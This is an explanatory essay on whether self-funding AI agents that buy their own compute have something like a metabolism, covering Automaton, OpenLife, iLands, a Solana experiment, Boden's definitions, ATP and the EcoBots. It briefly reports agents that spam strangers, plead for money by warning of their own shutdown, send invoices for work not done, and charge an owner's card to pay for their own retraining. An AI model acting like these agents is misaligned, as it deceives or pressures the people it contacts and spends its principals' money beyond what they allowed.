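# Whether buying compute with earned money is an analogue of metabolism

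## What is a self-funding AI agent, and why is its budget called a metabolism?

A self-funding AI agent is a program that holds money, can earn more by working, and pays from its balance for the computation it runs on. With most AI systems, a company or a user pays for the computation, and the bill doesn't affect what the program does. A self-funding agent usually keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, because anything that holds the wallet's secret key can spend from it, while a bank would ask for a person's identity documents. When the money runs out, the agent stops. People who build these agents often call the budget a metabolism, after the chemistry that keeps organisms alive, and some go further and call the agents a form of life. How good the comparison is depends on what happens to the money after the agent spends it.

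### What the agent consists of

A self-funding AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's weights are the stored numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up the trained model. Training sets these weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Running the model to produce output is called inference. It costs money because every fragment of text requires another round of arithmetic with the weights on specialised chips.

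Few agents have such chips to themselves. Most buy inference from a provider, a company that owns and maintains the machines and usually charges by the amount of text it processes. The provider also keeps the weights, and uses the same weights to serve many customers at once.

A model alone does nothing between requests and keeps nothing from one request to the next. The scaffold, ordinary software around the model, makes up for both. It runs the model on a schedule, sends it text and gives it tools by carrying out the commands in its output, such as fetching a page or sending a payment. It also stores notes from earlier sessions in plain documents called memory files and adds them to the model's input at the next session. The agent is therefore spread across several places. Its scaffold and memory files are typically on a rented server, its wallet is an entry in a public ledger, and the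 model's weights are on the provider's machines, which would keep running without this customer.

### One turn of the loop

The best-known design of this kind is Automaton, open-source software that the company Conway Research launched in February 2026. The project's description, *Automaton*, defines the word in the style of a dictionary entry, and the second sense is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

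A person has to start the agent. The installer asks for a name, the creator's wallet address and a "genesis prompt", the initial instruction telling the agent what to do. The software then generates a wallet for the agent and obtains the credential it needs to buy services, after which the agent's loop runs by itself.

At each turn the scaffold combines the agent's identity, credit balance and history into one long text and sends it to the model. The model replies with an action, such as writing code, putting up a web service, registering a domain name or making a payment. The scaffold performs the action and adds the result to the text for the next turn. If a customer pays for the work, the money arrives in the agent's wallet as stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The agent spends it at Conway Cloud, the company's own marketplace, on the servers and inference it needs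 for its next turn. Between turns, a small background program called the heartbeat keeps checking the balance.

The agent's behavior depends on that balance, which Conway Research divides into four tiers. In the normal tier, the agent uses a leading model and a fast heartbeat. As credit falls, it enters "low_compute", where it switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops inessential tasks. In the critical tier, it keeps inference to a minimum and looks for any route to revenue. At zero it is "dead", and the loop stops. After the switch to a cheaper model, a different set of weights produces the output, but the agent keeps the same name, wallet and memory files.

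Stopping an agent that has run out of money is closer to billing than to physics, although Conway Research writes of such an agent, "This is not a punishment. It is physics." The provider serves customers who pay, and the scaffold contains a halt rule, which is software that stops the agent when its balance falls to a set level. Other builders have written the rule differently. On the platform build or die, which describes its agents in *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026), an agent with an empty deposit can no longer wake, but its owner has 24 hours to top up the account and revive it before the platform releases its server. iLands, another platform where agents look for paid work, makes an agent without funds dormant and keeps its records. Automaton's creator can also add funds by hand, using a command in the software.

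Within days of the launch, Christopher (2026) pointed out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that agent wallets, machine-to-machine payments and the heartbeat all already existed, and that Conway Research had combined them under the single constraint that the agent must earn enough to keep running. Christopher also noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at any meaningful scale.

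### Break-even and runway

Two pieces of arithmetic describe the agent's position. One concerns whether it supports itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent economically self-sustaining when the revenue it can expect covers its operating costs, so that it no longer depends on a human subsidy. In its shortest form the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

R is revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected value. C is the agent's total cost over the same period: inference, outside tools, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts.

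The other piece of arithmetic is the runway, a term from start-up finance for the time left before the money is gone. If B is the balance, c the cost per day and r the revenue per day, then

$$T = \frac{B}{c - r}$$

for as long as costs exceed revenue. When r reaches c the formula no longer gives an end date.

The eight highest-spending public agents on build or die had each been running for 37 days when the platform published its figures, and together they had spent $51.73 over 3,268 wakings. That comes to about 1.6 cents per waking, or 17 cents a day for each agent. At that rate, an agent with $15 and no income has a runway of about 86 days. If it earned five cents a day, it would have about 120. The platform uses the same calculation to label each agent's public profile "stable" (at least three days left), "warning" (fewer than three) or "critical" (less than one).

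An agent's runway doesn't show whether it breaks even, so a healthy balance is no evidence that the agent sustains itself. An agent that earns nothing will run for years if someone gives it a large enough deposit, and an agent that expects a small surplus can still run out of money after a bad week if it holds little in reserve.

### What metabolism does in a cell

Metabolism is the chemical activity by which an organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to power, build and replace its own parts. In a yeast cell in sugar water, for example, proteins in the outer membrane let sugar in. Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular reactions, break the sugar down step by step, and the cell stores some of the released energy in a small, rechargeable molecule called ATP. The cell then uses ATP to pump substances across the membrane, copy DNA and join amino acids into new proteins.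 Carbon dioxide, alcohol and heat leave as waste.

Two features of this chemistry matter for the comparison. First, sugar is material as well as fuel, so some of its carbon atoms end up in the cell's membrane and proteins. Second, proteins wear out, and the cell keeps breaking down old ones and making replacements, including for the enzymes that do this work.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this circular arrangement autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps making the components that carry out those processes, and so marks itself off as a unit. Their standard example is the cell, whose reactions make the enzymes that drive those reactions and the membrane that holds the cell together.

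### How software came to have a metabolism

The idea of programs that fund themselves is older than language models. In January 1998, the cryptographer Adam Back sent a proposal, *autonomous agents* (Back, 1998), to the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members worked on privacy technology. He wanted a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space, where anonymous mail forwarders and censorship-resistant file stores could run as programs that "must fund their own distribution". Their profits could go to their creators or pay for more copies. Back's only comparison with living things was the phrase "self propagate".

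Bitcoin gave such programs money they could hold. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces the Bitcoin version to a 2011 forum thread in which the developer Gregory Maxwell described an example called StorJ. In *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011), a file-hosting service charges for each day of storage and uses the income to rent its own servers. When it does well, it opens a copy of itself on another hosting service. It lacks the intelligence to find new hosts, so it buys instructions from people, who put up the starting cost and get their investment back with interest if the copy prospers. Maxwell concluded that StorJ would be "the first digital lifeform deserving of the name" because it would reproduce, improve gradually through mutation and maintain itself without a human in control. He did not use the word metabolism. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, when a copy's balance runs out, the server company deletes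 the account and the agent with it.

Ralph Merkle, another cryptographer, applied the comparison to Bitcoin itself. *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (Merkle, 2016) proposed a system of government run partly by software, and introduced the underlying technology by calling Bitcoin the first example of a new form of life. "It lives because it can pay people to keep it alive," Merkle wrote, and it would "starve to death" if its service became so obsolete that nobody would pay for it. Merkle also counted two other features as signs of life: anyone can run a copy of the code, and the network discards corrupted copies. The comparison to starving is loose, because Bitcoin has no money of its own to run out of. Its rules award new coins and fees to the people who run its machines, so starving would mean that those people lost interest and left.

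A contract on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments, came closer to an individual that has to eat. In *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (written in 2022), Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) describe Ether, the network's currency, as "a kind of energy" because every operation on Ethereum costs Ether. Each of their agents is a small program with a genome, a string of values that determines a branching, coloured figure. The agent sells images of this figure. Once it has enough Ether, it copies itself with a mutated genome, so agents with popular images leave more offspring. The population had reached 225 on a test network, where the currency has no market value.

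A program on Ethereum cannot start by itself; an outside account has to call it first. Masumori and colleagues therefore had the agent pay callers slightly more than the call costs them, which gives strangers a reason to call it. Once it is called, the agent's code determines what happens next.

Hu and Fangting (2025) use the word "metabolism" in *Composable Life*, a work of design fiction about the first suicide of an artificial creature on a blockchain. An AI agent there can run for as long as its wallet has funds for the network's fees, which they call "on-chain metabolism". By 2026 the usage had spread to working systems. *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents on an energy budget, describes metabolism as "budget logic", and *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), on an autonomous blockchain agent, cites Maturana and Varela's book on autopoiesis alongside the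 Ethereum contract. Agents now make the comparison themselves. For *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) commissioned an article from an iLands agent under the name of Sarah Kelly, and the agent told readers to think of its balance as metabolism. People had been writing this way about programs that pay to run for years, so the agent's choice of words is poor evidence about its nature.

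### Three claims in one word

People who call a budget a metabolism may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The running-cost claim is that the agent uses up something that has a price. This is true of every computer program, and of appliances such as refrigerators. Hu and Fangting's definition of "on-chain metabolism" requires no more than this, because an agent can meet it whoever funds the wallet. In the samiopenlife blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an OpenLife agent's text likewise calls its daily allowance of $30 "the minimum viable metabolism", although the agent's earnings were not paying for that allowance, as the title shows.

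The earning claim is stronger than the claim that running costs money, because it adds that the agent keeps running only if it does something to bring the money in. Automaton fits this claim, at least as Conway Research presents it, and so does Maxwell's file service. A corner shop that must sell enough to cover the rent is in the same position. The break-even condition specifies exactly when the agent's continued running depends entirely on what it does.

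According to the remaking claim, what the agent buys goes into making the agent, as sugar goes into making the cell. This part of metabolism is the easiest to leave out of the comparison. The iLands article that Bronsdon paid for compares the body turning food into everything you do with the balance turning tokens into everything the agent does, but it omits that food also builds the body.

We can check the claims about cost and earning from an agent's accounts, but to check the claim about remaking we have to look at what its spending changed. The ledger records a payment for inference the same way whether it rebuilt part of the agent or kept a service running for another minute. The blog post *The King and the Wizard* describes an agent that finds its model too weak for a task, charges $47 to its owner's credit card for further training, and downloads the new weights. The post calls AI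 systems that direct computing toward their own continuation "a metabolism", and here the purchase does alter the agent's central component. But the owner pays, so the example meets the remaking claim but not the earning claim. Automaton is meant to earn the money it runs on, and it can use inference it has paid for to edit its own source code and rewrite SOUL.md, a memory file that describes its identity. But the four tiers don't require it to make such changes, and an automaton that never changed a line would keep running as long as its balance stayed above zero.

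## What has happened to AI agents that had to pay for their own running?

Few recorded agents have earned enough to cover their running costs, and the best-documented ones kept running because people gave them more money. Two research projects from 2026 give detailed figures, and both call their budgets a metabolism. OpenLife put language-model agents on the open internet and left them to find paying work. Keisuke Suzuki charged a small neural network a fixed sum for every step on a test blockchain and gave it no way to earn the money back. The other records come mostly from companies that host such agents, people who received the agents' emails, and posts the agents generated about themselves.

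### OpenLife's six agents

Atsushi Masumori and colleagues, whose group had earlier built the Ethereum contract that sells images, started the first *OpenLife* agent, sami, on March 27, 2026. Five more followed, named liv, nyx, uro, me and ne. The published account covers about twelve weeks, to mid-June. Two of the agents used Anthropic's Claude, two used Google's Gemini, one used OpenAI's GPT, and nyx used a smaller model that ran locally. None had an assigned task. Every model call reduced the agent's budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as "operational death". For nyx the deductions were presumably bookkeeping, since no outside provider charged for its model. People opened accounts for the agents, repaired faults and installed changes the agents had asked for.

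The starting balance was $600, and the agents were to run until it was gone. *OpenLife* does not specify whether each agent had $600 or all six shared it. The first is more likely, because *$600 to Live*, a post under the name sami openlife, gives $600 as sami's own budget and describes it as enough for thirty days, or $20 a day.

At first, sami spent much of its money checking whether it had anything to do. The scaffold woke the agent every five minutes, day and night, and each waking cost a few cents. Even at three cents each, 288 wakings a day would have cost $8.64. *Week 1*, another of sami openlife's posts, puts their share of the budget at 85 percent. The researchers then lengthened the interval between wakings.

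None of the agents earned enough to keep going before the balance ran out. From May 9 the researchers gave them $15 a day to keep running, which they call a basic income. An empty budget was originally supposed to end an agent's run. Under the allowance, an agent that overspends stops only until the budget resets at 7 a.m. Tokyo time, according to samiopenlife in *What $15 a Day Buys You*.

The first sale came around day 85. Sami had compiled its essays into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on a payment platform, where a stranger bought a copy for $5. At $15 a day, that pays for

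$$\frac{\$5}{\$15\ \text{per day}} \times 24\ \text{hours per day} = 8\ \text{hours}$$

Sami would have to sell three copies every day to replace the allowance, not counting any platform fee. The sale shows that an OpenLife agent could choose a product, make it and find a buyer without anyone assigning the job, but it is far from showing that the agent could cover its running costs from sales.

Sami's blog gives larger totals, but each is a daily rate multiplied by the number of days, not a record of actual spending. One post gives $870 over 58 days, or $15 a day, and another gives $2,370 over 79 days, or $30 a day. Both calculations apply a single rate from the beginning, although the agents had a fixed balance until May 9. Both posts also report $50 from an early contract to build a bot, which *OpenLife* doesn't mention. Masumori and colleagues count the $5 as the first income from outside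 any task they had assigned, so the contract may have been an assigned job, but this isn't clear from either source. The $50 would pay for another three days and eight hours at $15 a day.

The researchers give two explanations for the shortfall. The internal one is that the agents' software wasn't yet good enough at sustained work that nobody had set for it. They observe that a language model that is good at solving problems it is given is much weaker at finding the problems worth solving for its own survival. The external one is that the internet offers agents almost no way to earn, because sign-up forms, phone verification and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) are designed for human users. By mid-June the researchers thought that only the internal gap had narrowed.

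The blog's record of failed attempts is consistent with the external explanation, but it is also consistent with poor work by the agents, and it is hard to tell from the revenue figures which was responsible. samiopenlife lists a ban from one publishing site, a suspension from another, rate limits on a third, rejected bids on one job market and no demand on another, all within the first 40 days. Some of the agents' mass posting had drawn complaints that it was "slop", and a site may ban an account either because its output is poor or because its owner is a machine.

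The researchers changed the agents' instructions while the experiment was running, so its behavioral results can't be separated from the effects of those changes. They also write that they "claim neither closure nor autopoiesis". Closure here means operational closure, in which each process in a set enables, and is enabled by, others in the set. Neither property would show up in a budget log, however well the agents had done, because both concern how a system's parts support or produce one another.

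A more dramatic version of the experiment has since circulated. In Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, the researchers walk away, five agents run out of money and shut down, and sami supports itself. Enterprise DNA, a training company, took this from a single thread on X and warned readers to treat the details carefully. *OpenLife* contradicts its main points, at least up to mid-June. It reports that the researchers stayed involved throughout that period and that from May 9 the allowance kept the agents, including sami, running.

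### Suzuki's charge on a test blockchain

Suzuki's agent, in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, is much simpler. It is a neural network with 416 weights that turns five input numbers into five output numbers at each step. An ordinary workstation does the calculation and produces a mathematical proof that the step is valid. A program on Solana's devnet, a public copy of the Solana blockchain for testing software, checks the proof and records the step. The devnet's currency is free and has no monetary value.

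For every step it accepts, the program takes 10,000 lamports, the smallest unit of Solana's currency, from the agent's account. It refuses any step if the account holds 10,000,000 lamports or less. In the longest run the account started at 12,000,000 and stood at 10,320,000 after 168 steps. The number of steps still available was therefore

$$\frac{10{,}320{,}000 - 10{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = 32$$

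The run ended before the agent's money ran out. If it had continued, the program would have accepted step 200 and refused step 201. Suzuki tested the refusal separately by draining another agent's account below the floor, and the program rejected that agent's next step as intended.

Suzuki supplied all of the money, and the agent never earned any. The charge for each step paid for nothing, because the program sent the 10,000 lamports to an address that destroys them. The agent's "metabolic" account didn't cover the real costs of running it. Proving each step took about 53 seconds on the workstation's graphics card, and the transaction fees came from a different account, which Suzuki had also funded. If the charge had been one lamport per step, or a million, the network would have performed the same calculation for as long as the account allowed. The connection between fuel and activity is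 tighter in a yeast cell, because the sugar itself supplies the energy for the cell's work.

The floor is also a choice. An agent that reached it would stop with five-sixths of its starting money left. Suzuki describes the result modestly, as "involuntary expenditure rather than economic self-maintenance", and leaves income for later work.

The experiment improves on OpenLife in that nobody can now lower the floor or waive the charge, because Suzuki gave up the power to alter the blockchain program on August 2, 2026. Masumori and colleagues, by contrast, replaced their rule about exhaustion when it was about to end the agents' runs. But someone can still top up the account in Suzuki's experiment. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative work about agents that outlast their owners, describes an agent on a blockchain that can only go bankrupt. It freezes when it can't pay for its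 next transaction, and a payment from anyone revives it, even decades later.

Another 2026 project added income to the arrangement, but only in simulation. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers that pay their own rent in Bitcoin and buy more servers, much like Maxwell's proposed file service. The software ran on simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and a server rental market. In one run the fleet had no income, so it spent its starting money and expired on a predictable schedule. In the other, the designer set the fleet's income at ten times the minimum it needed, which was the number of servers multiplied by the daily rent. This is a fair test of whether the software pays its bills and copies itself correctly, but not of whether anyone would pay for the service, which the thesis leaves to a live trial.

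### Agents looking for customers

The largest population of agents with a budget is probably on iLands. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, described the platform's economy in a statement that Smith (2026) reposted. Tang calls its tokens "basically metabolism". These are credits worth about a tenth of a cent each, not the units of text that a language model processes. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent spends about 230 a day, or 23 cents. Of more than 27,000 agents, 173 (less than one percent) had run out of tokens.

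This survival rate is less remarkable than it looks, because an agent could keep running for weeks without earning anything. At 230 tokens a day, the starting grant lasts between 13 and 43 days with no income. Tang also writes that the company is covering a lot of the computing cost itself.

Many of the agents tried to earn money by sending email, and by September 2026 their messages were in the news. *The Worst Spam Emails* (Tedium, 2026) and *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) covered them as spam. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) described agents that asked for $20 and warned that they would otherwise be shut down, although an iLands agent without funds only goes dormant. One of them, Yun, wrote to Tangermann's publication that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days.

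The agent that called itself Sarah Kelly did better. Bronsdon paid it $5 for an article and $3 for a longer version. If all $8 reached its balance, it received 8,000 tokens, enough for about 35 days at the platform's average rate. The agent's article puts a full day's activity at between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens, so the money might last only a few days. Even so, the agent probably earned more from the job than the job cost at the platform's own prices. But Bronsdon bought the article out of curiosity about how such an agent lives, and sami's one recorded sale was a book of essays on living AI. The market for machines' accounts of having to pay for themselves is too limited to support 27,000 agents.

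Bottleneck Labs tested a broader range of business in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). It gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours their combined revenue was zero. One model had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, all of which the company voided, and almost every agent spent most of its time asleep. This is rather discouraging evidence about agents' ability to earn, though three days is a short time to start a business. The inference cost about $2,800, or $133 a day for each agent. The agents had only $2,100 between them, so they can't have been paying for all of it, and their running didn't depend on what they earned.

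Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that did better, publishing more than 2,000 blog posts and earning about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. Its total costs may well have been lower than that, but the revenue figure alone doesn't show whether it made a profit. Qu and colleagues say that, as of April 2026, the field lacked comprehensive tests that measured revenue and cost together. They found limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions.

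Automaton, the software that made the idea famous, seems to have no systematic public record of how many agents people started, how long they ran or what they earned. There are individual posts, such as *Surviving as an AI Agent* by Fortune Cat, in which an agent on Conway Cloud reports running for more than 230 hours (about nine and a half days) and having a balance of about $7.61. That is long enough to show that the payments worked, but these figures don't show how much of the money came from customers and how much from the person who set the agent up.

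The platform build or die keeps a public list of its stopped agents, *The Graveyard*, which had 66 entries in a version from May 2026. Not all of these were business failures. Some are labelled "user killed", and one is a test bot that repeatedly wrote the date to a file, read it back and slept for five minutes. An earlier announcement by the operator on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, counted 13 dead out of 23 agents, including one that spent $11 a day on a Claude model and lasted less than a week. build or die also advertises that "many" agents earn money and that those covering their costs can run indefinitely. The claim about running indefinitely follows from arithmetic, but the operator needs to give a number to support "many".

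Cutting costs has been easier than finding income. *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (Dutch AI Agency, 2026) describes four coding agents that shared a wallet holding the equivalent of €100, under rules that set their joint spending at €1.50 a day. Once there were two agents, the rate fell to €1 a day, which made the money last longer without any sale. The project estimated that the wallet would last about 113 days.

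Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* compared an agent that could process 10,000 tokens of text with one that could process a million. The agent with the smaller budget kept returning to how much it had left, combined its requests to save tokens and ruled out plans it didn't have enough tokens to finish. The other agent surveyed the options, opened an account on a site that pays tips in Bitcoin and submitted five answers for a possible $10, but the site's users approved none of them. Scarcity changed how the first agent worked, even though no money had changed hands. Whether that kind of response gives an agent norms of its own is a separate question from whether it can cover its running costs.

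### Solvency and metabolism

Better models may well close the gap between income and costs, and some agent may soon cover its own costs for a year. That agent would fully meet the earning claim, but earning isn't part of metabolism. A goldfish in a bowl metabolizes just as a wild carp does, even though its owner provides all its food. So whether an agent earns its money or relies on an allowance, as OpenLife does, doesn't count for or against the comparison with metabolism.

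A goldfish uses some of its food to renew its body, so one test of the analogy is whether the money an agent spends renews any part of the agent. Suzuki's agent fails this test because its weights were identical at step 1 and step 168, and its payments went to an address that destroys money. OpenLife is less clear-cut. Its agents bought inference from models that the purchase left unchanged, but they used some of that inference to write scripts and to revise the memory files that shaped their next session. If the money renewed any part of the agents, it was these scripts and memory files.

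## Is using and budgeting energy enough to count as metabolism?

How closely a budget resembles a metabolism depends on how strictly metabolism is defined. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher of cognitive science Margaret Boden distinguished three senses of the word, each stricter than the last. She was writing about artificial life (A-Life), the study of lifelike behavior in programs, robots and chemistry. Some A-Life researchers believed that a creature existing only inside a computer could literally be alive, a position called strong A-Life.

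Boden thought the dispute depended on metabolism. The usual list of vital properties includes self-organization, reproduction, adaptation and responsiveness. A program can arguably have all of these, because we can describe them purely in terms of information. Metabolism is the obvious exception, since it involves matter and energy.

### Boden's three senses

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolizes if it depends on energy to exist and keep existing. Virtual creatures meet this definition because cutting the power would destroy them, as Tom Ray and Christopher Langton both pointed out. Ray is a biologist whose program Tierra contained strings of self-copying code that competed for computer memory, and Langton gave the field of artificial life its identity. A self-funding agent and a spreadsheet both meet the definition for the same reason. Boden observes that an active volcano also needs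 huge amounts of energy to exist, but it doesn't collect, store or budget that energy the way living things do.

The second sense therefore adds an energy reserve. Each creature has its own finite packet of energy, which it spends on its behavior, and it dies when the packet is empty and it can't get more. Around 1950 Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, that meet this condition. They ran on batteries and periodically stopped what they were doing to recharge. Many A-Life programs give a simulated animal an energy level that rises when it eats and falls when it fights. But that level is only a number, and the computer draws the same electricity whatever the number is. Boden concludes that these programs simulate an energy reserve without having one. The second sense therefore includes some robots but excludes creatures that exist only in software.

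The second sense also takes the creature's body for granted, which biologists don't do. In the third sense, an organism uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its body as well as to behave. Boden argues for this sense from physical constraints. An organism can't create matter from nothing, so it has to make its own molecules out of what it takes in. Like everything else, it tends toward disorder, so it needs a constant exchange of energy with its surroundings. If it took in energy only at the moment of use, the first shortage could kill it, so organisms that store some have a great advantage. To store energy, an organism has to convert it into a substance and later convert it back, and these conversions produce waste that it has to neutralize or excrete. Boden infers that metabolism needs a complex chemistry in which building up and breaking down stay in balance.

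According to *Importance of Energy, Dietary Protein Sources, and Amino Acid Composition*, about 20 percent of the energy a resting person uses goes to breaking down and remaking proteins, and the heart's proteins typically last about 30 days.

Boden uses the bodily sense of metabolism to exclude both virtual creatures and the robots of her day. Her main example is *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game whose animals, called norns, have a simulated biochemistry of 255 chemicals. Some of the simulated reactions model the processing of glucose. The game's main designer, Steve Grand, regarded norns as primitive forms of life. Boden answers that a norn contains no actual glucose and so has no metabolism. She excludes robots because, although they use real energy, people build and repair their bodies.

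Boden's standard doesn't require carbon-based chemistry, so an artificial organism with an exotic biochemistry could be alive. Boden also would not call a frozen spore dead if it could resume its metabolism, so an iLands agent that goes dormant for lack of funds doesn't fail her test for that reason alone. Dormancy would count more against the agent by Maturana and Varela's standard, since they hold that any interruption of autopoiesis ends the living thing.

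### The wallet as an energy reserve

A self-funding agent is most likely to count as metabolizing in the reserve sense. It has a private, finite wallet that it can refill by working, and it stops when the wallet is empty. Automaton rations its balance through the four tiers, and *OpenLife* reports that pressure on the budget led agents to save, wait and change strategy. Unlike a norn's glucose, the money isn't simulated, since a provider will refuse to run the model without it. Keisuke Suzuki's blockchain agent is closer to the norns in this respect, because the lamports it lost at each step didn't pay for any of the computation.

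But a wallet contains no energy. In a power cut, one of Grey Walter's tortoises with a charged battery keeps rolling. An agent with $1,000 stops as soon as its provider's machines lose power, and it can't use the money to run itself until the power returns. Boden expected organisms to store energy because it carries them through periods when no new energy is available. The agent's balance instead carries it through periods without income.

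A refrigerator on a prepaid electricity meter is in much the same position as the agent. It stops when the credit on the meter runs out, but that credit isn't energy stored in the refrigerator. Unlike the refrigerator, the agent can earn more credit and decide how to spend it. That makes it a far more interesting machine, but the money in its wallet still isn't stored energy.

On a strict reading, then, the agent doesn't have a metabolism even in Boden's second sense. It would have one if we loosened the definition of a reserve to include anything a system can exchange for energy, but then a shop that holds cash would have one too.

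### A balance compared with ATP

The comparison between money and energy has some support in the language of biology, where ATP is commonly called the cell's energy currency, a phrase Boden also uses. ATP and money are similar in that both are general-purpose. A cell can use ATP to contract a muscle, fire a nerve or copy DNA, and an agent can use dollars to buy inference, rent a server or register a domain name. Prepaid credit is less flexible. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a cryptocurrency tied to the cost of computation, points out that an agent can't hand its prepaid inference to another agent or move it from one vendor to another.

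The similarity weakens when we look at quantities. *High-Energy Phosphates and Ischemic Heart Disease* puts the human body's ATP at about 0.1 mole, or 50 grams, and daily use at 100 to 150 moles, or roughly 50 to 75 kilograms, so each molecule must be used and recharged 1,000 to 1,500 times a day. For a sedentary man of 70 kilograms, a biochemistry textbook from Macmillan gives daily use of 83 kilograms from a stock of 250 grams, or about 300 cycles. Both sources put daily use at roughly a person's body weight and differ mainly on how much ATP is present at any moment.

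These figures give ATP a runway. If the body stopped recharging it and kept using it at the same rate, the supply would last

$$\frac{50\ \text{g}}{75\ \text{kg per day}} \approx 1\ \text{minute} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{250\ \text{g}}{83\ \text{kg per day}} \approx 4\ \text{minutes}$$

depending on whose numbers we use. The build or die agent with $15 and no income had 86 days. Cells also don't run their ATP down and fill it up again as an agent does with its balance. In *Quantifying H+ exchange from muscle cytosolic energy catabolism using metabolite flux*, a study of muscle chemistry, the concentration of ATP falls by less than 30 percent even under extreme exertion, and the text states outright that resting ATP "is not an energy store". Body fat is a better match for a bank balance, since it builds up in good times and shrinks in bad ones. Even so, fat contains the energy that the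 body will later use, and the body can burn it without finding a seller.

ATP and money also differ in what happens when they are spent. A cell releases energy by splitting a phosphate group off ATP, which leaves a smaller molecule called ADP. Both pieces stay in the cell, which uses energy from food to join them again. When an agent pays its provider, the money leaves the agent, and the provider can spend it again. The agent keeps nothing it could recharge, so it has to get new money from somebody else. Money circulates through an economy somewhat as ATP circulates through a cell, but in that comparison the economy corresponds to the cell, and the agent is one of many places the money passes through.

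Cells use ATP as a building material as well as an energy carrier. They remove two of its three phosphates and build the rest into RNA, which they use to make proteins. A stablecoin balance is a ledger entry, and no part of it can become part of the agent's code or memory files.

Money also differs from ATP in that it doesn't run down on its own. Enzymes in a working cell split ATP continuously, so a cell that stops making it will soon have none. An agent that shuts down its server and buys no inference can have the same number of dollars ten years later. Organisms can seldom stop using energy like this, although spores may come close.

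### What a dollar or a molecule of ATP will buy

What an agent's balance will buy depends on the provider's prices. Li and colleagues call the amount of standard computation that a balance can pay for the agent's "execution capacity". In its simplest form,

$$E = \frac{B}{p}$$

where B is the balance and p is the price of one standard unit of computation. The agent can lose capacity without spending anything. If the price of everything the build or die agent buys doubled, its runway would fall from 86 days to 43, and if the price halved, the runway would rise to 172. Neither change would require the agent to do anything.

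Li and colleagues simulated this with a fixed balance and computing prices that fluctuated and sometimes jumped. When the balance was in dollars, the agent's capacity fell by as much as 24.7 percent, equivalent to a price rise of about a third. When it was in ClawCoin, whose value follows an index of inference prices, the largest fall was 1.9 percent. They designed the coin to have this effect, so the useful result is the size of the loss in dollars, though this depends on the price shocks they chose.

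The amount of energy released by splitting ATP varies too, but for different reasons. In standard chemical notation it is

$$\Delta G = \Delta G^{\circ\prime} + RT \ln \frac{[\text{ADP}][\text{P}_i]}{[\text{ATP}]}$$

ΔG is the change in free energy, the energy available to do work, and a more negative value means more is available. The first term on the right is the value under standard conditions, about −30 kilojoules per mole. R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, and the square brackets stand for concentrations, with Pi for free phosphate. If the fraction rises tenfold at body temperature, each mole of ATP yields about 6 kilojoules less. The cell prevents this by converting ADP back to ATP almost as fast as ADP appears. So the energy a cell gets from each ATP depends on the laws of chemistry and on concentrations the cell controls. An agent can shop around for a cheaper model, but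 it has no comparable control over how much computation a dollar buys.

ClawCoin would give agents some protection against rising inference prices. Each coin is a claim on a reserve of dollar-backed assets, not stored computation, and is worth more dollars when inference gets more expensive. The protection depends on the reserve, which agents share, whereas an animal burns its own fat. When Li and colleagues tested a sustained rise in prices together with a rush of agents cashing in their coins, the system paused after honoring 61 percent of the requests within the period they measured.

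### Robots that eat

Food gives an organism both energy and the material to rebuild itself, whereas a wallet contains no energy. The EcoBots, a series of robots built in Bristol, are an intermediate case because they ran on food, but the food didn't become part of them. Their power came from microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and pass some of the released electrons to an electrode, producing a current.

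*Artificial Metabolism* (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, 2003) describes EcoBot I, a 960-gram robot powered by eight microbial fuel cells containing the gut bacterium *E. coli* and fed on sugar. The current was too weak to drive the motors continuously, so the robot stored charge in capacitors and released it in bursts, moving toward a light and then stopping to recharge. Efficiency was about 1.56 percent.

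*Artificial symbiosis* (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, 2005) describes EcoBot II, a robot whose fuel cells used bacteria from sewage sludge and were each fed one fly. Every 14 minutes it moved for two or three seconds, covering two or three centimeters. It also measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. On one feeding it ran for an average of 11 days and traveled two meters. The experimenters put the flies in the cells and, for the first five days, also wetted the electrodes by hand.

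*EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) presents a robot that could do more of the work itself, collecting food and water, digesting the food and getting rid of the waste. It ran for seven days until a mechanical failure required human intervention, as digestion had done nothing to maintain the parts that failed.

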